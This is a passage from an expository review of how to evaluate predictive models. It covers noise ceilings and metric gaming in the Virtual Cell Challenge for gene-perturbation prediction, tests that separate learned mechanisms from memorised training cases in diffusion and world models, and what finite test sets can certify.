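The two halves of the cells score 0.372 against each other, so a perfect prediction would score about √0.372 = 0.61. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all perturbations are equally noisy and ignores noise in the control cells. OCCAM's 0.40 is about two thirds of 0.61. A network can average out noise, and so score higher than a single repeat while still missing much of the real response. Bendidi and colleagues therefore call the comparison between halves "not a strict performance ceiling". Using one half of the cells to predict the other still recovered more than twice as many changed genes as OCCAM.

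The same reasoning explains why predicting "no change" has a smaller error than using the other half of the cells as the prediction. The average squared error is 2N for a noisy repeat and S + N for "no change", so "no change" has the smaller error whenever S is smaller than N, which is when the two halves have a correlation below 0.5. The table uses absolute errors, but the pattern is the same. In the H1 stem cells, where the halves had a correlation of 0.888, the repeat's error was less than half that of "no change".

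H1 also shows why a model's score needs a noise estimate. Noise explains hardly any of the shortfall in OCCAM's correlation of 0.107 on H1, but it explains a large part of the shortfall on HepG2. The estimate applies only to a given number of cells. With four times as many HepG2 cells in each half, the formula predicts that the correlation between halves would rise from 0.37 to about 0.70. Both halves also come from the same laboratory and batches, so a repeat elsewhere would probably agree less well.

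A model can also appear to score higher than the noise should allow because of how the tester calculates the changes. Suppose that a perturbation has no effect and a model correctly predicts the unperturbed profile. If the tester subtracts the same noisy control average from both the prediction and the measurement, the two changes share that average's noise. With equal numbers of control and perturbed cells, their correlation would be about 0.71, even though there is no effect to predict. Bendidi and colleagues avoided this by using separate control cells for the two changes, and a prediction of "no change" then had a correlation of almost zero.

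### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used such scores to rank entrants in a public competition, the Virtual Cell Challenge. Entrants received the measured effects of perturbing 150 genes, could check their predictions for 50 more on a public leaderboard, and finally had to predict the effects for 100 others (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). The cells were the H1 stem cells that Bendidi and colleagues later used. The ranking combined scores for recovery of significantly changed genes, identification, and mean absolute error, each scaled against a simple baseline.

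More than 5,000 people registered and over 300 teams made final submissions, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The organisers acknowledged that perturbation models did not yet win consistently. They also added a "Generalist Prize" based on a wider range of scores, and a team from the biotechnology company Altos Labs won it.

Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a simple regression model, first described in 1970, led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. The model also did well on the wider range of scores. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, team member pablormier named the lack of biologically meaningful and robust metrics as an important problem.

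Some entrants found they could raise their scores without improving their predictions. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics (2025) describes how increasing the variance of the predictions or putting them on a logarithmic scale could multiply a score several times over. In some cases, random data treated this way beat the top models. Chu, commenting on the results, writes that the best teams did use biological knowledge but did not try to predict effect sizes accurately. Two of the three scores didn't depend on effect sizes, and beating the baseline on the third was nearly impossible.

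In the four-gene example, tripling the specific part of each effect makes the error four times that of always predicting the average, but raises identification from 0.5 to 1. A team that expects a poor error score anyway can therefore benefit from exaggerating the effects. Keeping the final 100 genes secret until the last week prevented teams from tuning their models to those genes, but they could still tune them to the scoring formula.

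The organisers drew a similar conclusion in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), which states that no single metric captures a model's quality and that a narrow scoring function gives entrants an incentive to optimise the metric instead of the biology. The final ranking for 2026 combines six scores. The task is also harder, because entrants must make predictions for kinds of cells absent from training.

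### Scores to report together

Adding scores helps only if they catch different errors. For a model of cells, a sound test would report at least these:

| Score | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Mean error over all genes | Effects of the wrong size, and changes in genes that should stay the same |
| Weighted error | Missing changes in the few genes that respond |
| Correlation, with the average perturbation as reference | Predicting only the shared effect |
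| Identification | Predictions that hardly depend on the perturbation |
| Energy distance, if the model generates single cells | The wrong spread, or a missing group of cells |

Reporting these scores separately is better than combining them into one number, because a combined score would let good identification compensate for useless effect sizes. Each score also needs to be shown beside the result of a simple predictor suited to the test, such as the additive rule for new pairs. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* also recommends a regularised linear model, to show whether a nonlinear network adds anything.

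The same table should include a repeat of the experiment, with as many cells as the model generates. Larger samples make smaller changes statistically significant, so otherwise more genes could count as changed just because the model generated more cells. Reporting strong and weak perturbations separately would also show whether a low score comes from the model or from effects too small to measure.

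Which score should count most depends on what the predictions are for. A laboratory choosing ten genes to test next mainly needs a model that identifies the right genes, while one that wants to know how strongly a treatment will act needs a model that predicts the size of the effect accurately.

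## Telling a learned mechanism from memorised cases

A model can beat every baseline and come close to the noise ceiling without learning the mechanism if its training data include cases similar enough to those in the test. Researchers use "memorisation" to mean several different things, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

| What the model does | Test that detects it | What a model that passes could still be doing |
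|---|---|---|
| Copies a training example | Compare how close generated and held-out examples are to the training data | Assembling copied parts |
| Reuses parts or structure of training examples | Compare small regions, or train two models on separate halves of the data | Making an error that both halves of the data encourage |
| Imitates the nearest training case | Test where the nearest case and the law give different answers | Following another rule that agrees with the law at those points |
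| Returns an average effect | Check that predictions change correctly with the condition | Imitating the nearest case |
| Repeats a test it met in pretraining | Use new tests with invented rules or constants | Adapting a similar case from pretraining |

### Copies of training examples

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. An image at distances of 2 and 10 is a copy by this rule, while one at 8 and 10 is not. The rule would miss a copy of a picture that occurs twice in the training set, because the copy's two nearest training images would be equally close.

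It also gives no indication of how close a genuinely new picture would be. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use held-out real examples as a reference. They measure the distance from every generated and every held-out example to its nearest training example, then pair each generated example with each held-out one:

Δ = share of pairs in which the generated example is further from the training data

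If the model has learned the distribution, Δ should be about ½. A much lower value indicates copying. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they calculate:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Here m is the number of generated examples, n is the number of held-out ones, and U is the number of pairs in which the generated example is further away. With m = n = 100 and Δ = 0.35, U is 3,500 and Z is −3.7, which would be very unlikely for a model that had learned the right distribution.

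A model can copy in one region and generate poor, distant examples in another. If half of its outputs are exact copies and the other half are further from the training data than any held-out example, Δ is exactly ½. Meehan and colleagues therefore group the training data into clusters and calculate Z for each. In one VAE trained on handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a model might still copy in regions whose shape the clusters don't follow. The number of held-out examples also limits the number of clusters. For the image generator BigGAN, Meehan and colleagues had only 50 held-out images per class, enough for three clusters.

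The usual scores for image quality don't detect copying. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) used two standard distances between distributions to compare a diffusion model's output with its training images and with test images. By both measures, the distances to the two sets stayed nearly identical throughout training, even as the model went from producing new images to copying its training images. This is because the training and test images come from the same distribution, so output that is close to one set as a whole is also close to the other.

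Passing a copy test, which checks whether a generator's output duplicates its training data, is weak evidence that the generator has learned a mechanism. If it slows a ball from a speed of 6 to 4, the video may differ from every training video and still break the law of motion.

### When copying sets in

A diffusion model that removed noise from its training data as accurately as possible would generate nothing but copies. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the formula for the estimate that minimises the training error. For a noisy input x, noise level σ and training examples xᵢ, it is:

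best estimate = sum of wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the training set contains only the numbers 2 and 4, and the noisy input is 2.9. At σ = 2, the best estimate is 2.98, close to the training average of 3. At σ = 0.5 it is 2.62, and at σ = 0.2 it is 2.01, almost a copy of the nearest example.

Real networks usually stop short of memorising their training data. Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. The models began to reproduce training photographs after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the model generates good new images.

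One explanation for why larger training sets delay copying is that the best estimate has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and sharp detail around each training image. Networks learn the smooth part first. Larger sets still delayed copying when every training step used the whole set, so that each photograph was repeated equally often regardless of the set's size. Repetition of individual photographs therefore does not explain the delay. Wider networks began to copy sooner. Beyond a certain number of images, which depends on the network, the network lacks the capacity to store them and should never copy them, however long it trains.

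Dodson and colleagues found that copies of training images form at medium noise levels during denoising. They trained one model on 1,000 images and another on 50,000. In 256 samples, the first model produced copies 92.2% of the time and the second produced none. They then swapped one model for the other during part of the denoising. Using the 50,000-image model only at medium noise levels eliminated the 1,000-image model's copies, and the reverse swap raised the copying rate from 0% to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise made almost no difference.

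Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that models trained on large datasets rarely copy training examples because developers stop training long before copying would begin. They argue that what a network learns before that point is a more pressing question.

### Separate halves of the data

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then generated images from both using the same starting noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, they generated distorted versions of their training images. With 100,000, the two models generated faces that were nearly identical to each other and no longer resembled their training images.

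The agreement between the two models is good evidence that the output doesn't depend on individual training images. But as Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge, both models could be wrong. The researchers also trained networks on artificial images for which they could work out the best way to remove noise. The networks still tended to use wave-like patterns that suit photographs, even where those patterns made the result worse.

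The same caution applies to extrapolation and to agreement between training runs with different random starting points. Two video generators trained on separate halves of a set of videos with speeds from 1 to 4 might both slow a ball moving at speed 6 to speed 4. This would suggest that the error comes from the range of training speeds or the type of network, not from particular videos.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and compared their outputs throughout training to see how a model's dependence on its data develops. The outputs became more alike at first, then began to diverge, with features that resembled each model's own training images, while the error on held-out images was still falling. Fewer than one in 1,000 generated images counted as a copy by the one-third rule. Developers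 often stop training when the held-out error is lowest, but by then these models' outputs were already biased towards their own training data.

The researchers attribute the drift to the order in which networks learn. Coarse features are much the same in any sample of faces, but the finer details a network learns later depend more on which faces it was trained on. They found the same pattern in artificial sequences for which they could calculate the correct answer.

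### Structure and parts without whole copies

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this kind of dependence structural memorisation: a model systematically treats training data differently from unseen data, whether or not it copies any example. One of their measures adds the same amount of noise to training images and unseen images and compares how well the model restores them:

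relative gap = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

Errors of 0.12 and 0.10, for instance, give a relative gap of 0.2. The gap was largest at medium noise levels and grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. Another test took the model's predictions of finished images partway through generation and compared each with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar unseen ones. As training went on, the predictions moved closer to the training images relative to the unseen ones, but their similarity to the unseen images did not fall.

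A model can also combine patches copied from different training images into an image that is far from all of them. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks in which each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood. They derived a formula that matches each neighbourhood of a noisy image to patches of the training images. The formula needs no training apart from setting the neighbourhood size, yet it predicted the individual images that trained networks generated, typically explaining about 95% of the variation. According to the theory, such models draw the wrong number of limbs because distant parts of the image are no longer coordinated late in generation.

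Physical laws often connect distant parts of a scene, such as two balls about to collide, so a mosaic can look right in every local region and still violate those laws. The theory is less complete for networks with attention layers, which link distant regions. For these networks, the formula explained about 77% of the variation.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) separates near-exact copies of training images from template copies, which reuse a training image's general design. In the older image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, near-exact copies had an average similarity score of 0.79 and template copies 0.43. Marion and Wu count an image as a copy only if it scores above 0.6 on the same kind of measure, so they would miss a typical template copy from that model.

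Comparing patches or layouts as well as whole images would catch more of this reuse, but it would not show whether the reuse is a fault. Every correct video of a ball moving at constant speed has the same structure, so a model that has learned the law of motion should reproduce that structure.

### Choosing a test point

To test whether a model follows a law, a tester can start by writing down what each rival explanation predicts. Suppose the training videos show balls at speeds spread densely and evenly from 2.5 to 4.0. The table gives the speed each explanation predicts for the generated ball.

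| Speed in the test | Law of motion | Nearest training case | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | about 2.6 | 3.25 |
| 3.25 | 3.25 | about 3.25 | 3.25 |

A ball at 1.5 distinguishes between all three explanations: the law, the nearest case and the average. A ball at 2.6 rules out the average but barely distinguishes the law from the nearest case. At 3.25, even a model that ignores its input gives the right answer.

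Measurement noise makes the choice of input speed more important. Suppose the speeds in generated videos vary around each explanation's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the input speed is 1.5 and the generated ball moves at exactly 1.5, that result is e^(1²/(2 × 0.3²)), or about 260, times as likely under the law as under imitation of the nearest case. If the input speed is 2.4 and the ball moves at exactly 2.4, the ratio is only 1.06. Ten such videos would raise it to 1.7. This calculation assumes the videos are independent. Each therefore needs its own sampling seed, because some generators in *PhysWeep* had a different default for each seed.

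The tester also needs speeds such as 1.0 and 5.0, because a model that produced 1.5 for every unfamiliar ball would pass the first test. A result of 2.0 in that test would fit none of the three explanations and might be a compromise between the law and the nearest case. The mirrored videos of Kang and colleagues showed that "nearest" also needs a careful definition, because a model may compare pixels rather than speeds.

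When the system has many variables, the tester can build a rival model that memorises cases instead of working out its predictions by hand. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for a pendulum in *Recovered or Memorized?*. They trained 35 versions of TD-MPC2, a network that predicts how a system responds to actions. Their memoriser finds the recorded state most similar to the current one, returns what followed it, and repeats from there. Their score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting that the pendulum won't move.

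TD-MPC2 with its standard settings scored 0.58 at ten steps ahead, and the memoriser scored 0.28. The network was significantly better in six of the seven settings tested. At 25 steps, no setting did significantly better than predicting no movement.

Francisco and colleagues then changed the network's latent state and compared the effect on its predictions with the effect of the same change in a simulator. A network that didn't respond to the change would have a relative error of 1. The network's average error ten steps ahead was between 1.29 and 1.61, which is worse than not responding. On the original test, a simulator with badly wrong physical constants scored about 0.59, much the same as the network. Beating the memoriser therefore did not show that the network had learned the pendulum's law.

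Both halves of this result have weaknesses. The memoriser could look up only a quarter of the recorded data, which made it easier to beat. In the intervention test, the researchers assumed a linear relation between latent states and measurements, so some of the error may come from how they read out the response.

Another approach is to sort test cases by whether stored examples could answer them. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes WARC, a model that learns the rules of an unfamiliar video game from one recording and then makes predictions for other recordings. With more examples, WARC's predictions improved even for new situations, reaching about 80% accuracy for key presses and 70% for clicks after 10 to 19 examples. If WARC only stored examples, more of them would help only when the same action occurred again in the same place. In the next level of the game,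 accuracy for clicks was only about 40%.

After learning how an object moves, WARC predicted the same movement the first time a wall was in the way, so in its prediction the object passed through the wall. Memorised cases would not explain this error either. WARC had generalised beyond its examples, but to a rule that was too simple.

In the gene experiments, some baselines ignore the condition and predict the average effect. A model that beats them may still copy the effect of the most similar gene in the training data, so the comparison should also include a baseline that does this. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations of AI systems in general should distinguish systems that score alike but use different strategies.

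### Models with unknown training data

These comparisons work properly only if the tester can identify the nearest training case. For a commercial generator, the tester can instead invent a rule that the training data are unlikely to contain. For example, a ball might rebound to 37% of its previous height, so a drop from 100 centimetres gives bounces of 37, 13.7 and 5.1 centimetres. Unusual constants are safer than familiar fantasies such as upside-down gravity, which already appear in films and illustrations.

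*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, an image benchmark built around altered rules from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each of its 1,092 scenarios has three prompts. If the rule were the direction of gravity, one prompt would describe an ordinary fall, another would state that gravity points sideways and describe where the object ends up, and the third would state only the altered rule, leaving the model to work out the result.

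The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompts and scored the images from 0 to 1. Five of the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the candidate scenarios, mostly because the outcome was visually unclear or the required reasoning was faulty. The table shows six of the 14 image models.

| Image model | Ordinary rule | Altered rule, outcome described | Altered rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
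| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

All 14 models did worse on altered rules. The drop from the first column to the second can't come from failing to work out the outcome, because the prompt describes it. The drop from the second to the third is better evidence of such a failure, and for Nano Banana Pro it is only 0.09. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before drawing, did better than BAGEL on both kinds of altered prompt.

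The scoring exaggerates the differences somewhat. If a model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, Lei and colleagues set its scores on the altered versions to zero, which lowers weaker models' scores most. Nano Banana Pro also came first on all three kinds of prompt when a Qwen model scored the images, so its lead doesn't depend on a judge from Google, which makes both Gemini and Nano Banana. The automatic judges agreed less with people on altered rules (0.58 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) than over all prompts (0.71 and 0.76).

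Lei and colleagues argue that familiar associations from training make the models perform worse, but their further experiments support this only in part. When they reduced the task to simple symbols, FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with ordinary rules and 0.52 with altered ones, while Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both. These two models apparently have trouble applying rules of any kind. Replacing the names of objects or attributes with descriptions, which should weaken the associations, raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.09. Familiarity with object pairs did matter, since all ten open models scored lower on unusual pairs than on common ones.

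A low score on altered rules also doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the real ones. A generator might reproduce Earth's gravity accurately in every scene but be unable to depict any other gravity. A high score doesn't necessarily show that the model learned a mechanism from images, because the part of the system that processes language may have worked out the result in words before the image generator drew it.

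CF-World is public, so later models may train on its prompts. Keeping a new test private prevents this, but the test can still contain familiar cases. For example, a new video of a ball moving at speed 3 doesn't test extrapolation if the model trained on other videos at that speed. It is better to choose new rules and constants at random for each evaluation, which a program can do for bouncing balls or for logic problems like Batzoglou's. The tester then knows the correct answer, and it can't have been published beforehand.

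### What a finite test can justify

A large enough store of memorised cases could imitate any rule on any finite test. For simple systems, the store can be small. To predict speeds between 1 and 4 to within 0.05, a model could copy the nearest of 30 evenly spaced cases. But the number of cases grows quickly as more things vary. If four quantities vary independently and each needs 30 values, the model needs 810,000 cases. A model that only copies cases from inside the range cannot predict speeds well outside it that accurately, however many cases it stores.

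Test results are therefore best treated as evidence for one explanation over another. The result for the ball at 1.5 strongly favours the law over the nearest case, by a factor of 260. But it doesn't rule out an explanation the tester didn't consider, such as a rule that holds down to a speed of 1 and fails below that.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out mathematically which claims a finite number of tests can support. Claims about average performance are the easier case. To estimate a model's average score in each of m unrelated environments to within ε, a tester needs at least on the order of m/ε² tests. If the environments overlap, one test can count towards several of them, and the number needed is roughly proportional to:

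(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how far the environments differ from a common pool of test cases, and δ is the acceptable probability of error. If each environment uses a different half of the same pool, V is at most 1. With δ = 5%, increasing the number of environments from 10 to 1,000 then less than doubles the number of tests needed, whereas unrelated environments would need a hundred times as many. The tester has to know the environments in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of environment.

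Claims that a model follows a rule without exception are much harder to support. For a task with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible inputs, it is easy to write a program that is right everywhere except on one block of 2,001 consecutive inputs. If the tester doesn't know where the block is, 137 million tests have at most a one in four chance of hitting it. Wu and colleagues prove that this limit holds however the tests are chosen, even if each choice depends on earlier results.

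The proof assumes that the model could fail anywhere. Wu and colleagues also give an example with a more limited set of possible models. A parity function checks whether an odd number of switches in some fixed group are on. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that the model is some parity function, a wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) describes a similar need for a strong assumption when the tester can't inspect the software's code. Without one, such as a limit on the software's number of internal states, tests can't establish that a learned description of the software is correct.

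Nobody has a comparably short list of possible rules for neural networks. A finite test can still support a claim if the tester specifies the range of conditions and the tolerated failure rate. For example, if 300 balls with speeds drawn at random between 0.5 and 6 all keep their speed to within 0.1, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails for fewer than 1% of balls drawn the same way.
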